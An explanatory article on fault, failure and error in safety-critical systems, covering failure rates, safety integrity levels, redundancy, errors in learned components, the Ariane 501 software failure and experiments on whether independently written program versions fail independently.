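# Software faults, hardware faults and model errors in safety-critical systems

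## Random failures, systematic failures and learned components

A safety-critical system can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment if it malfunctions. Examples include aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes, reactor shutdown systems and radiation therapy machines. None is perfectly safe. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety as a risk below the level that society tolerates in a given setting, where risk depends on how often a harm occurs and how severe it is.

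Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that concerns electronic and programmed equipment. Its basic standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, covers industrial equipment in general. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and aviation has its own documents, such as DO-178C for software. Engineers in all these fields distinguish random failures from systematic ones. Random failures come from physical breakdown, and engineers can measure their rate but can't predict when one will happen. Systematic failures come from a mistake in the design and recur whenever the same circumstances do. According to the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), engineers concentrated on random failures when safety functions consisted of hardware alone, and shifted their attention to mistakes in design and development as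 software spread.

Components learned from data, such as neural networks, do not fit neatly into the distinction between random and systematic failures. A trained network can give the same answer to the same input every time, as an ordinary program does, but its developers mostly specify and test it by how often it is wrong.

### Fault and failure

A failure is the event in which a component or system stops meeting its requirements. Lundteigen and Rausand's university lecture slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the example of a shutdown valve that has to close within 15 seconds. A valve that takes 16 seconds has failed, even if it then shuts tight. Whether an event counts as a failure therefore depends on a requirement stated beforehand. Stating that requirement is easy for a valve and much harder for a camera system that has to recognise a child.

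A fault is a defect in a component, such as a broken transistor or a wrong line of code, whether or not it has had any effect yet. Sources define the word differently. The international electrotechnical vocabulary, which Lundteigen and Rausand quote, uses "fault" only for the state of a component that cannot perform its function. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, follows Jean-Claude Laprie and uses it for the cause of a possible later failure. RVS's *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter of a safety textbook, includes causes that have not yet led to a failure. The causal sense suits software better, because a wrong line of code exists from the day a programmer writes it but may do no harm for years.

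The meaning of "error" is even less settled. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on showing that an airliner's systems are safe, uses "error" to mean a mistake by a developer, pilot or mechanic. Such a mistake may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. In machine learning, "error" usually means a wrong output, or the difference between the function a model has learned and the correct one.

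### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as a failure "occurring at a random time" that results from degradation of the hardware. Degradation mechanisms include corrosion and the slow thinning of a wire under current until it breaks. *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, a guide by the engineering company eInfochips, gives the ISO 26262 definition as a failure that occurs unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and follows a probability distribution, with no mention of degradation mechanisms.

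IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate it. ISO 26262 has nearly the same definition, judging by the paraphrase in Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*.

Replacing a broken component with a new one of the same type fixes a random failure, but not a systematic failure caused by the design. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the example of a designer who specified a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needed a 5-volt one. A replacement capacitor of the same type has the same weakness, and so does every other unit of that model. All software failures are systematic under the definition because programs do not wear out, but systematic failures also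 occur outside software. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples include a valve installed in the wrong direction and a gas detector whose covering the installers forgot to remove.

Systematic failures are not always foreseeable. Lundteigen and Rausand, following another ISO report, write that a systematic failure occurs when a condition triggers an existing fault. They add that if the triggering condition arises at random, one can argue that the failures occur at random too. For example, a division routine that goes wrong for one rare pair of numbers is deterministic, but its failures appear random to a user who has no control over which numbers turn up.

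The distinction is no clearer for hardware. The Analog Devices post observes that when a chip maker's engineers examine parts returned by customers, they may well find that a wider track or a denser piece of metal at one spot would have prevented the failure. A design change would then have eliminated it, which is almost the definition of a systematic failure. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, found the IEC definition of random failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that alter a bit in memory. Such an event happens at a random time but need not degrade the chip. The Analog Devices post concludes that the uncertainty may matter little to a working engineer, because IEC 61508 prescribes measures against both kinds of failure. This is reasonable as long as every failure is covered by one set of measures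 or the other.

### Failure rates and numerical targets

The failure rate, usually written λ, describes random hardware failure. It is the expected number of failures per hour of operation among components that still work. Over a component's life, the rate tends to follow a bathtub-shaped curve. It is high at first because of manufacturing defects, roughly constant during a long middle period called the useful life, and high again at the end as parts wear out. During the useful life, a component's age has little effect on its chance of failing in the next hour.

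If a component fails at a constant rate λ, its probability of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), and for short times its probability of failing is close to λt. If λ is one in a million per hour, the component has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. An engineer can check the rate by running 1,000 such components for 1,000 hours each, and should see about one failure. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that users often experience higher rates than manufacturers quote, because manufacturers count mainly random failures within the useful life, while users also see wear-out and systematic failures. Analysts also often assume a constant rate where it does not quite hold.

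Regulators set targets in the same unit. The FAA grades failure conditions by severity and sets an allowable average probability per flight hour for each grade. A "major" condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one no more than about once in 10 million. A "catastrophic" condition, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

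The one-in-a-billion limit dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of them. It therefore set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one per billion flight hours for each. Although this figure rests on round numbers, the FAA has kept it because the safety of aircraft in service has stayed acceptable. The agency also says that meeting the limit is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

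For industrial equipment, IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure probabilities. For protective functions that act continuously or often, the measure is dangerous failures per hour. For those that act at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, it is the average probability that the function fails when needed.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Probability of failure when needed (rare use) |
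|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

To illustrate the scale, the National Academies place traffic lights at SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls at SIL 4, although aviation uses its own grades.

No one can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by waiting for failures, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure the much higher failure rates of single components and use them to calculate the rate of combined failures. In one of the FAA's examples, an aircraft is lost only if a hidden failure, present with probability 1 in 1,000, is combined with a further failure that occurs at a rate of one in a million per hour. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is correct only if neither failure makes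 the other more likely.

### Integrity levels for software

Software has no such target. Pai, a safety engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) that in conventional aircraft, engineers allocate numerical safety objectives only to hardware items, and that the guidelines for software intentionally avoid failure probability. Car makers take a similar approach. Tudoor notes that an ISO 26262 analysis of systematic failures does not cover how probable they are.

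A thousand capacitors age separately, so testing them gives a thousand pieces of evidence about their failure rate, but a thousand copies of a program contain the same faults, so running them all on the same inputs provides no more evidence than running one. Developers correct the faults they find and cannot count the ones they have not found. Testing every case would reveal the faults in a simple device. For complex, interconnected systems, the FAA considers exhaustive testing either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system, or impractical, because it would require too many tests.

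Engineers can control how carefully people write and check the program, and an integrity level grades that care. Aviation has development assurance levels, or DALs, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic down to E. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs; ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) lists four, from A, the least stringent, to D. An industrial SIL specifies both a probability band for hardware and a set of recommended development methods for software. Under DO-178C, the tests of a Level C program must execute every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

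An assurance level describes how people worked on a product. It does not measure how often the product fails, and the guidelines do not support inferring that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Pai describes numerical objectives and assurance levels as addressing different concerns but linked by severity, since a worse possible outcome requires both a higher level and a lower permitted probability of hardware failure.

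### Redundancy and common-cause failure

Redundancy is the use of several components for one task, so that the system survives the failure of some of them. A common arrangement has three computers that calculate the same command and a vote that passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. Let each computer fail with probability p during a flight, independently of the others, and assume that the voting device itself works. The vote fails if two or three computers fail. There are three ways to pick the two that fail, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The total is

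3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.0001 (1 in 10,000), this is about 0.00000003 (3 in 100 million), so three ordinary computers together are less than 1/3,000 as likely to fail as one.

This calculation holds only if the computers fail independently. A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant components from a single cause, and even a small proportion of such failures dominates the result. Suppose that each computer still fails with probability 1 in 10,000, but that one in every hundred of its failures comes from an event that stops all three, such as the loss of their common power supply. That event has a probability of 1 in a million, so the vote now fails with a probability slightly above 1 in a million, about 34 times the earlier figure. Using more reliable computers would hardly reduce it.

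The FAA lists many possible shared causes of failure: fire, leaking fluids, excessive voltage, a sensor that supplies several systems, and mistakes in requirements, design or maintenance. Comparing components does not always reveal a shared failure. In an ISO example, a system compares readings from two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, the difference stays small and the system keeps using a false temperature.

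A design fault is the extreme case, because three computers running the same program on the same input all produce the same wrong answer. The vote is unanimous, and the arrangement fails exactly as often as one computer would. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore treat defences against systematic faults as defences against common-cause failures too. Another remedy is design diversity, in which separate teams build the components differently, hoping that they will not share faults. Under US aviation guidance, any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its probability.

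### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose developers fitted its input-output behaviour to examples instead of writing rules for it. To build a stop-sign detector, for example, they collect images, label those that contain a stop sign, and run a training procedure that adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters until its outputs closely match the labels. According to Delseny and colleagues, data largely determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions largely determine that of classical software.

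According to the same white paper, machine-learning algorithms are "fundamentally stochastic", whereas Pai describes a trained model as deterministic. The two descriptions are compatible if the first refers to training and the second to use. Training involves chance, through the sample of examples and often through random starting values. Once the developers freeze the parameters, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so it will repeat any error when given the same input. Pai therefore calls both its correct and incorrect answers systematic.

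A deterministic function can still have a failure probability, because the inputs arrive with probabilities. Pai's definition, in slightly simplified notation, is

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the component answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. In words, one adds up the probabilities of the inputs that the component gets wrong. Take a program that accepts 10,000 different inputs, all equally likely, and is wrong on three of them. It fails with probability 3 × 1/10,000 = 0.0003 per use. A tester who draws inputs by chance will see about three failures in every 10,000 runs, scattered without pattern, though nothing inside the program is random.

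The failure probability depends on both the program and its input distribution, which is how often each possible input occurs in real use. If the same code moves to a site where the three bad inputs make up one use in a hundred, its failure probability rises from 0.0003 to 0.01. The National Academies describe the same effect in medicine, when a hospital uses an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital with a very different mix of patients. Three copies of the program that receive the same input all fail on the same three inputs, so a three-computer vote leaves the probability at 0.0003. Putting 0.0003 into the formula for the vote would wrongly give about 3 in 10 million.

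Engineers therefore have to specify the conditions under which a failure probability applies. A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is supposed to work, such as freeways by day in good weather.

The sum holds for both handwritten programs and neural networks, but developers can do more with it when they have a written specification. They can then recognise the three wrong answers, trace them to a line of code and correct it. A correct function from images to answers certainly exists in some sense for a stop-sign detector, but no one can write it out. The examples serve as the specification, and the National Academies point out that they always leave it incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible input. The developers can only estimate the sum from a sample, and the estimate is good only if the sample resembles real use. The lack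 of a written specification also limits formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or network meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. It is unclear how one would specify mathematically that an image contains a car.

A model error is a wrong output from a learned component when the hardware works and the code executes correctly. When the ISO/IEC report appeared in 2024, the mature functional safety standards did not cover artificial intelligence, and some explicitly forbade its use. Pai expects aviation rules to require both an assurance level for learned components, as for software, and a numerical safety objective, as for hardware. Engineers still disagree about whether a model error is systematic, random or something else.

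## Ariane 501: one software fault in two identical computers

Ariane 5 was a European satellite launcher, the successor to Ariane 4. Its first flight, number 501, left Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up about half a minute after lift-off. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, estimated that the failure cost 1.9 billion French francs, about 370 million US dollars, and delayed the programme by a year. The European Space Agency and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an independent board of inquiry under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), appeared six weeks after the accident and is the main source on it. The board found that a software fault had shut down two guidance units whose hardware was still working.

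### The flight

Ariane 5 steered by swivelling its engine nozzles. Its main computer controlled the nozzles using data from an inertial reference system, a unit that calculated the rocket's orientation and movement using gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the main computer could switch to.

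The alignment function in each unit's software prepared the sensors before launch. It found the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation, on the assumption that the launcher was standing still. The function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results were meaningless. One result was the horizontal bias, or BH, a number related to the horizontal velocity that the sensors measured.

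The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with an enormous range, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. During the flight BH rose above the upper limit, and the conversion raised an exception, a signal that an instruction cannot finish normally. The program had no instructions for handling an excessive BH, so the unit followed its general rule for exceptions and shut down.

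The timings below follow the board's report. They count from H0, the command to ignite the main engine, about seven seconds before lift-off.

| Seconds from H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The alignment function begins its last 50 seconds of operation |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The active unit shuts down |
| About 37 | The nozzles swing to their extreme positions and the rocket veers off course |
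| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| About 47 | The alignment function would have ended |

When the active unit failed, the main computer could not switch to the backup, which had stopped one data cycle earlier. The active unit was by then sending a diagnostic bit pattern in place of some of its measurements, and the main computer used this pattern as flight data. It therefore calculated a large deviation from course that had not occurred, and swung the nozzles to correct it. The rocket turned until it met the oncoming air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. The aerodynamic load separated the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed.

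The misread data determined how the rocket broke up, but the loss was inevitable once both units had stopped. Le Lann therefore treats the mixing of error messages with flight data as a separate fault that could endanger a later flight, though fixing it would not have saved this one.

By design, only the first unit to fail transmitted the details of its failure to the ground. To learn how the other had failed, investigators had to recover it from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad and read its memory.

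### Why the conversion had no protection

The alignment function ran after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier Ariane rockets, a late hold in the countdown could force the launch team to repeat the normal alignment, which took at least 45 minutes, and so miss a short launch window. Keeping the function running until the ground equipment had regained control allowed them to restart the countdown quickly. They used this feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the rocket would have software in common with its predecessor. The board presumed that they were reluctant to change software that worked well.

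The lack of protection was also deliberate. The engineers had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, and checks take processor time. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of an error like the one in flight 501. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, because they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

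This reasoning about BH was correct for Ariane 4, but horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5. If BH had grown in proportion, even a fourfold margin on Ariane 4 would have been too small on Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

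Ariane 501 is an extreme example of how a program's failure probability depends on its inputs. With the alignment function running, the same code was safe on Ariane 4's normal trajectory but certain to overflow on the trajectory that Ariane 5 flew. A long record of successful Ariane 4 flights was therefore no evidence about whether the code would overflow on Ariane 5.

### A remedy for random hardware failure

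The unhandled overflow destroyed the rocket because the specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. Restarting it in flight was not feasible because the unit could not easily work out its orientation again.

The board traced this rule to a "culture within the Ariane programme of only addressing random hardware failures". If a component breaks in one unit, that unit's data may be wrong, so it makes sense to turn it off and use the other. Colin O'Halloran, a board member who examined the code, found the same assumption there. He explains in Welcome to the Jungle's article *The Ariane 5 Failure* that the software's detection logic treated the overflow as a sign of a hardware error.

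Switching to a backup helps only if the backup is unlikely to fail for the same reason. On Ariane 501 the backup was practically certain to fail the same way, because both units measured the motion of the same rocket and ran the same conversion. If the value exceeded the limit in one unit, it also did in the other, so the pair was no safer against this fault than a single unit.

Le Lann pointed out that a third or fourth identical unit would have failed too. He also criticised the board for describing the rocket's redundancy as considerable, since two identical units are the weakest form of redundancy. In his view, designers must either prove that the design of identical units has no faults or use units that differ from one another. Experiments are needed to determine whether differently written programs fail independently.

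The shutdown rule turned an error in a useless calculation into the loss of all guidance. The board suggested that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, and recommended confining an exception, where possible, to the task in which it occurs. In this case, the unit could have stopped the alignment and kept navigating. The risk of this policy is that a unit with broken hardware might keep sending false data. The best response to an exception therefore depends on its cause, and the Ariane designers had allowed only for hardware faults.

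The board also objected to the view that software is correct until shown to be faulty. It preferred to presume software faulty until shown to be correct, and observed that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". *Software Never Fails*, an essay on accident analysis from Entropic Thoughts, argues that a design error is a constant property and not an event, so Ariane's software never failed. The distinction is useful, but the guidance units did fail, because they stopped providing the data the rocket needed.

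### The missing test

The supplier tested the inertial reference system rigorously for environmental conditions, but no one tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. Engineers cannot reproduce a launch's accelerations on a test bench, but they can feed the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable imitates the rocket's rotation. According to the board, such a test would have exposed the problem. The supplier did not run it because the unit's specification did not include the trajectory.

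The project had another opportunity to find the fault when it simulated complete flights at a separate facility. It originally planned to include the real units, with artificial signals replacing their sensor readings, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of the units instead. The engineers considered the real units fully qualified, and the test signals would have been too imprecise to check navigation accuracy. They also found it hard to simulate failures with real equipment. Another difficulty was that the unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6 milliseconds.

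The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought they missed the purpose of the test, which was to find out whether the whole system worked together. A less accurate simulation with the real software would have been more useful. After the accident, investigators ran that software on a ground computer with data from the flight, and it failed in the same way.

### The dispute over the root cause

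The board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". Other specialists accepted its account of the events but disagreed about what kind of mistake caused them, and therefore about what would have prevented it.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argued in *Design by Contract* that the conversion itself was defensible, because engineers need not check for a condition they have shown cannot occur. The mistake, in their view, was to reuse the code on another rocket without stating precisely the conditions under which it worked. They proposed that every reusable routine should begin with a precondition, a requirement on its inputs written in the program itself. Here it would have stated a maximum for BH. Testers could have had the computer check it automatically, and reviewers would have compared it with the values expected on Ariane 5. They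 thought this would probably have prevented the accident.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubted it. He noticed that their sample precondition checked the number after its conversion to an integer, too late to prevent the overflow, which occurred during the conversion. The precondition also set no lower limit. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they show that programmers can get preconditions wrong too. His more serious objection was that the reviewers would not have had the Ariane 5 trajectory, and that tests without it would never have violated the precondition. Leaving the check on in flight would not have been enough either, because a violation raises an exception, and any exception shut the unit down. Garlington put more trust in a test of the integrated system. Jézéquel replied that the article had been much less ambitious than Garlington supposed.

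A precondition would have shown reviewers the limit on BH, but they would also have needed to know the value BH would reach on Ariane 5. Le Lann saw the failure to supply this value as the central problem. He argued that the programmers had correctly implemented an incomplete specification. The range of a rocket's horizontal velocity is a fact of physics, and the engineers responsible for the whole launcher had to provide it. If the same 16-bit conversion had been built into a chip, he argued, the rocket would have failed in the same way, and the board would have blamed a hardware design error. Even a proof that every module met its specification would not have saved the flight, because the specifications were deficient and a proof of code can exclude only the faults that its specification rules out.

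Le Lann's later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, attributes the failure solely to the lack of a requirement that alignment stop at lift-off. The title refers to an imaginary rocket, halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, that would have needed alignment in flight. On the next two Ariane 5 flights, 502 and 503, alignment was switched off after lift-off, so corrections to its code cannot explain why the overflow did not recur. The University of Bielefeld's summary of the debate, *The Ariane 5 Failure*, calls his argument compelling.

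Le Lann's imaginary chip shows that the fault, though systematic, had little to do with software as such. His claim of a single cause is less convincing, because the accident required a running alignment function, an unprotected conversion and a rule that shut down the whole unit. Switching off alignment is the simplest repair, but it would leave the shutdown rule in place, so another unforeseen exception could again stop both units. The board recommended switching alignment off, changing how sensors respond to errors, adding trajectory data to specifications, and testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible.

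### Static analysis after the accident

The loss also renewed the aerospace industry's interest in checking programs mathematically. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), researchers from INRIA, the French computer science institute, were commissioned to build a static analyser, a tool that examines a program without running it, to detect such overflows. Their academic tool, IABC, later became the commercial product PolySpace.

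One method calculates a range of possible values for each variable, which covers many possible runs at once. The lecture slides *Introduction* (Miné, 2012) reproduce the line of Ariane code that failed, which multiplies the variable BH by a scale factor and converts the result to a 16-bit integer. If the analyser can show that the scaled value always lies between −32,768 and 32,767, the conversion cannot overflow. Otherwise, it issues a warning. Some warnings will be false alarms about errors that could never happen. The IEEE Control Systems Society notes that, according to computability theory, no tool can find every error without false alarms, so designers have to balance missed errors against false alarms.

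The result for BH would have depended on the range of velocities the engineers entered. A sufficiently precise analyser would have cleared the conversion for Ariane 4's trajectory and issued a warning for Ariane 5's. It would also have issued a warning if they had entered no limit on velocity, but their own analysis had already listed BH among the seven variables at risk. They had dismissed the risk by reasoning about the wrong trajectory. An analyser would have helped most if they had run it again with Ariane 5's data.

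The launcher industry did adopt static analysis. MathWorks, which sells the static analyzer Polyspace, reports in *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability* that the launcher manufacturer EADS used the tool on 100,000 lines of code from its own programmers and from contractors. Le Lann asked whether experts had found errors in the rest of flight 501's software that would have destroyed the next rocket. The only informative answer he received was that they had found errors, but none that were fatal.

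## Do independently built versions fail independently?

Ariane 501 carried two identical guidance computers, so one design fault stopped both. The usual proposal for protecting against such faults is design diversity. In its best-known form, N-version programming, several teams separately write their own versions of a program to the same specification. The versions run on the same input, and a voter outputs the majority answer. Chen and Avizienis proposed the method in the 1970s as a software counterpart to redundant hardware.

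The benefit of building several versions depends on how often they fail together. Keeping the teams apart makes their work independent, but it does not guarantee that their programs will fail independently.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program was the decision-making part of a simple anti-missile system. It took up to 100 radar echoes as points in a plane, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had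 rewritten the specification before the experiment because an earlier one had exposed ambiguities in it.

The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set might have filtered out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference, or if it raised an exception.

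Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average failure rate was 0.0007, or 7 in 10,000. But the failures often coincided:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

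Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Some coincidences would occur by chance even if the programs failed independently. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability P₀ that no program fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The probability P₁ that exactly one fails follows similarly, and the probability of a joint failure is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this gives about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The standard deviation is about 11, so the observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson calculated 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

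They traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The shared faults they had analysed all affected programs from both universities, so teaching at one university could not explain them. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact mathematics, but a computer's rounding makes it go wrong in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students who had to test for this forgot the case of 180 degrees. This omission made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37.

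The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, from 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had worked for less than a year outside their degree courses. But experience did not obviously help. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults that caused failures coinciding with those of a student with no such experience.

Voting was still worthwhile. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, though this was over 20 times the rate of about 0.0000015 predicted by the formula for independent failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages. An aircraft flies with one particular group of three, and some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

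### Why isolated programmers make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained mathematically, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (NASA, January 1985), how programs can fail together even when their programmers don't communicate. They considered all the programs that people might write to a given specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of these programs that fail on input x. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on x, so θ measures how hard each input is.

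The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by the input distribution, is E[θ]. It is the failure probability of a single randomly chosen program. Now choose two programs separately. On a fixed input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

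The last step rearranges the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value for practically every input that occurs. Two programs therefore fail independently, on average, only if practically all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose that θ is 0.1 for 1% of inputs, the hard ones, and 0 for the rest. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two programs both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or once in ten thousand inputs. If their failures were independent, they would both fail only once in a million inputs, a hundred times less often. The failures are not independent because if one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

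Eckhardt and Lee had no data from which to estimate θ, the proportion of programs that fail on a given input, so they used invented values. In one case, no program failed on about 99% of inputs, and at most a tenth of the programs failed on any of the others. A single program would then fail on average twice in 10,000 uses. If programs failed independently, a vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion uses, but with the assumed variation in difficulty, 17 programs were needed to achieve that.

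Majority voting reduces failures on inputs that a minority of programmers get wrong, but increases them on inputs that most get wrong. If θ is 0.6 for some input, one program fails on it with probability 0.6 and a vote of three fails with probability 0.648. The vote's failure probability approaches 1 as the number of programs grows.

The model explains why failures coincide but cannot predict how often they will coincide in a new project. Estimating θ for a given input would require many independently written programs, which no manufacturer has.

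### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population. A manager can instead require the teams to use different programming languages, design methods or forms of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. If programs built by method A have difficulty function θ_A and those built by method B have θ_B, a randomly chosen pair fails together with probability

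E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. In the example above, suppose each method produces failures on 1% of inputs, again with θ = 0.1. If these are the same inputs for both methods, the pair fails once in 10,000 uses. If only half of them are the same, it fails once in 20,000. If none are, it never fails, which is better than if the two versions failed independently.

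In practice, this result gives only limited reassurance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from the Knight and Leveson data and found it positive. They found a negative value in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real project. Different methods should still do better than one method used twice if they are equally good on average and the system works as long as either program does. This does not always hold for a two-out-of-three vote. If a manager chooses a worse method only because it is different, the loss in that program's reliability may be greater than the pair's gain from diversity.

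### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the 1986 experiment as a test of N-version programming. The experiment mattered to the method because Avizienis had suggested that programs that had not gone through the usual verification could be combined into a highly reliable system at lower cost, which is plausible only if they rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

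The critics mainly complained that the students had followed a casual process, and argued that rigorous development and testing would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any earlier experiment at Avizienis's university, UCLA, for which failure rates were published. They also doubted that more testing would remove shared faults in particular, since testers may overlook the same cases as programmers.

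The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical to a fault in another program. Knight and Leveson objected that this was a count of faults, whereas a voter compares outputs. In their own experiment, programs had failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code. The UCLA papers did not report testing whether failures were independent. The UCLA experiment's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to differ.

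Joseph's more useful point was about the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed, but a voter that receives three different answers can detect an error. Knight and Leveson replied that the vote is meant to keep the service going, and that a system with no answer has stopped providing it. The right definition depends on whether the system has a safe state. On Swedish railways, two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. The flap control of the Airbus A310 similarly disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed, because the crew could land without it. In such systems, only identical wrong answers are dangerous. A computer that has to keep an aircraft stable has no safe state, so disagreement can be dangerous too.

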